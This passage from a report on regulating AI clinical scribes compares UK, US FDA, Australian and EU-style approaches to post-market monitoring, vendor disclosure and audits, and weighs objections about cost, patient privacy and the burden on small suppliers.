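| FDA discussion paper | Device makers, possibly with hospitals and professional bodies | Repeated tests, sampled reviews and some model changes, to the FDA | Undecided | No |
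| Published performance data | Vendors | Error rates by patient group, to everyone | None, unless buyers insist | Yes |
| Exempt device category in Australia | Makers | The product's existence, and serious incidents, to the TGA | Device law | Yes, by making them devices |
| Separate AI law | Makers of the systems that the law lists | Monitoring results and serious incidents, to an AI authority | A new or amended statute | Yes, if the law lists them |

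### The National Commission

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission concluded that Britain designed its rules for products that stay the same, whereas AI products may change quickly and work differently in different places. It found that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, which limits understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them. It recommended regular performance reports, a way for makers to report worsening performance, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and fines for makers that break the rules.

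Most of these proposals address failures seen with AI scribes. They also had wide support among respondents to the Commission's call for evidence, 65% of whom wanted more done on post-market surveillance. Respondents chose to take part, so they may care about the subject more than most people.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations. According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the agency will issue draft guidance by the end of December on how makers should handle changes to AI devices, and will publish a full timetable by spring 2027. The government will also explore staged authorisation, in which a new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe in practice. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares this to learner drivers'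 L-plates.

Nearly all of this applies to medical devices, but the MHRA had taken ordinary scribes out of that category six weeks before the Commission reported. The AI Airlock, in which the MHRA tests regulatory methods on real products, has a new phase that concentrates on post-market surveillance, but only developers of AI-enabled medical devices can apply. An earlier phase, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, used Tortus's scribe to study how added functions and everyday use change a product's class, and to test controls on performance drift and off-label use. Tortus could take part because it had declared its scribe a Class I device. A company that now sells a plain scribe without that status would not qualify.

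One recommendation does suit products of any regulatory status. The Commission wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility after a product is installed. A hospital could already write monthly note counts, audit rights and notice of model changes into a scribe contract. A GP practice with less bargaining power would probably need NHS England to negotiate the terms.

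Scribes could also be regulated as medical devices again. The Commission recommended updating the definition of a device, and in 2027 the MHRA will consult on which AI products should count as devices and in what class. If it consults early in the year, people will have to respond before HSSIB reports on whether scribes have harmed anyone.

### The FDA's trade of certainty for monitoring

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that software is hard to test fully before sale if it accepts any question and can answer the same one differently each time. The FDA therefore asks whether it could authorise some generative AI devices with less certainty about their benefits and risks if the makers monitored them more thoroughly afterwards.

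The monitoring might consist of repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. An audit of scribe notes would involve similar work. The FDA also asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

The FDA is considering several ways to handle changes to a device's AI model, from a note in the maker's own quality records to agency permission before release. Many products run on a model from another company, which may update it without telling the maker. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants to know how makers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Under another proposal, model developers could voluntarily file confidential information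 with the FDA for device makers to cite in their own applications. A scribe maker that uses another company's language model would also face unannounced updates, whether or not its product is regulated as a device.

The paper does not settle which functions are devices, as Covington points out, so it does not change the position of scribes. Makers of plain scribes also have no reason to accept monitoring in exchange for easier FDA review before sale, because they do not face that review.

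The FDA's paper is not binding. It contains 26 questions for the public, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and the FDA took comments until 19 October. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later.

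### Disclosure by vendors

Ekstrom wants vendors to publish their products' performance, broken down by patient group, as a routine condition of deployment. This could show, for instance, whether a scribe omits more from notes when a patient has a strong accent. Ekstrom also asks hospitals to register their evaluation plans before they introduce a scribe, and journal editors to require researchers to state which aspects of performance they measured. These measures don't need a regulator and apply to tools outside device law.

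A condition of deployment has no effect if hospitals buy tools that don't meet it, and vendors that choose their own tests can choose ones that make their tools look good. The Texas settlement with Pieces suggests that, at a minimum, anyone who publishes an error rate should also publish its definition and how they calculated it. It would be more useful still if vendors updated their figures after every model change, so that hospitals could see whether the new version was worse.

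### A lighter device category, or a law outside device rules

One option Prictor presented for Australian scribes is a lighter device category. It could work like the TGA's exemption for decision support software, whose makers notify the agency without registering. If the government put summarising scribes in this category, the TGA would know who sells them and makers would have to report serious incidents, but sales would not be delayed. The government would first have to decide that a summary is more than paperwork, a view the TGA currently rejects.

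A notified scribe would be in much the same position as a self-declared Class I scribe in Britain before July. The British experience suggests that the list of products would be useful, but that the TGA would receive few reports unless it also required audits.

A separate law for AI would avoid the argument about whether a summary has a medical purpose. The EU's AI Act is the nearest model, because it regulates some systems according to their use. Makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. Another legislature could classify writing clinical notes as a high-risk use and impose the same duties.

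Such a law would cover every scribe, whatever its maker says it is for. It would also create a second authority, probably with less clinical knowledge than the device regulator. A scribe that can also suggest diagnoses could fall under both, and users might report the same fault to two offices. These problems are manageable, but passing the law would take years, and the scribes would change many times in that period.

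### Objections about cost, privacy and small suppliers

Surveillance costs money that could pay for care. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, argues that AI-specific monitoring should be reserved for devices that have unpredictable output and could cause meaningful harm. It would leave the rest to the ordinary safety processes for devices. ABHI (2026), a trade body for British health technology companies, also opposes a single approach for all AI. It says existing controls may be enough for an algorithm that does not change by itself, while some higher-risk systems may need continuous performance data as well as incident reports.

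Both arguments are sensible, but neither clearly justifies exempting scribes from monitoring. A language model's output is unpredictable, and the dispute is about how much harm it can do. A scribe's model may not change by itself, but the vendor changes it, and the effect on doctors is the same. The cost of monitoring also looks small relative to the savings. UW Health saved $4.4 million by replacing most of its human scribes. If auditors cost $100 an hour, checking the flags on 25,500 notes would cost about $40,000, and the AI audit another $24,000. This estimate leaves out data agreements, privacy reviews and the first calibration, which could cost more than the audit.

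The privacy objection is harder to answer, because auditing notes against audio requires keeping the recordings. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and recordings can leak or become evidence in lawsuits.

However, a hospital does not need to keep every recording. The American health system that used scribes in 2.5 million consultations would need about 1% of its recordings to audit 25,500 notes. It could choose these at random, delete the rest at sign-off, finish the audit within a month and then delete the sample. Its own staff could do the work, so that the vendor never held the recordings. The staff would have to keep each recording linked to the patient until the audit ended, because an auditor who finds a missing allergy should correct the record.

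Two weaknesses would remain. Patients who refuse to let the hospital keep a recording may have more sensitive problems than other patients, so auditors would learn less about those consultations from the sample. If an auditor discovered that a fault had left allergies out of notes for a year, the hospital could not recover what the other 99% of patients had said. Keeping transcripts longer than audio would help, though it would reduce privacy somewhat further.

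Small suppliers have the strongest complaint. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's approach of regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry, favours vendors already prepared for regulation, and speeds up consolidation. Audits would also burden small vendors more, because finding a rare error takes the same number of notes whether a vendor has 50 customers or 50,000. An audit of 15,000 notes would be unreasonable for a company that drafts 20,000 a year.

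Regulators could ask each vendor to audit a fixed share of its notes. With a 1% share, the small company would check 200 notes, which could rule out only error rates above 1.5%, so patients would be less protected when their clinic used a small vendor than when it used a large one. A shared test would narrow this gap. A public body could keep a bank of staged consultations, with known symptoms, doses and allergies, and every vendor could run its scribe on them before each change of model. The FDA's paper suggests something similar for devices, with independent organisations possibly maintaining test data and doing some of the testing. The test would use no patient recordings, and the body that wrote it would bear most of the cost. Staged consultations are tidier than real ones, so vendors would still need to audit some real notes, but a small company could find out whether a new model leaves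 out allergies before any clinic used it.
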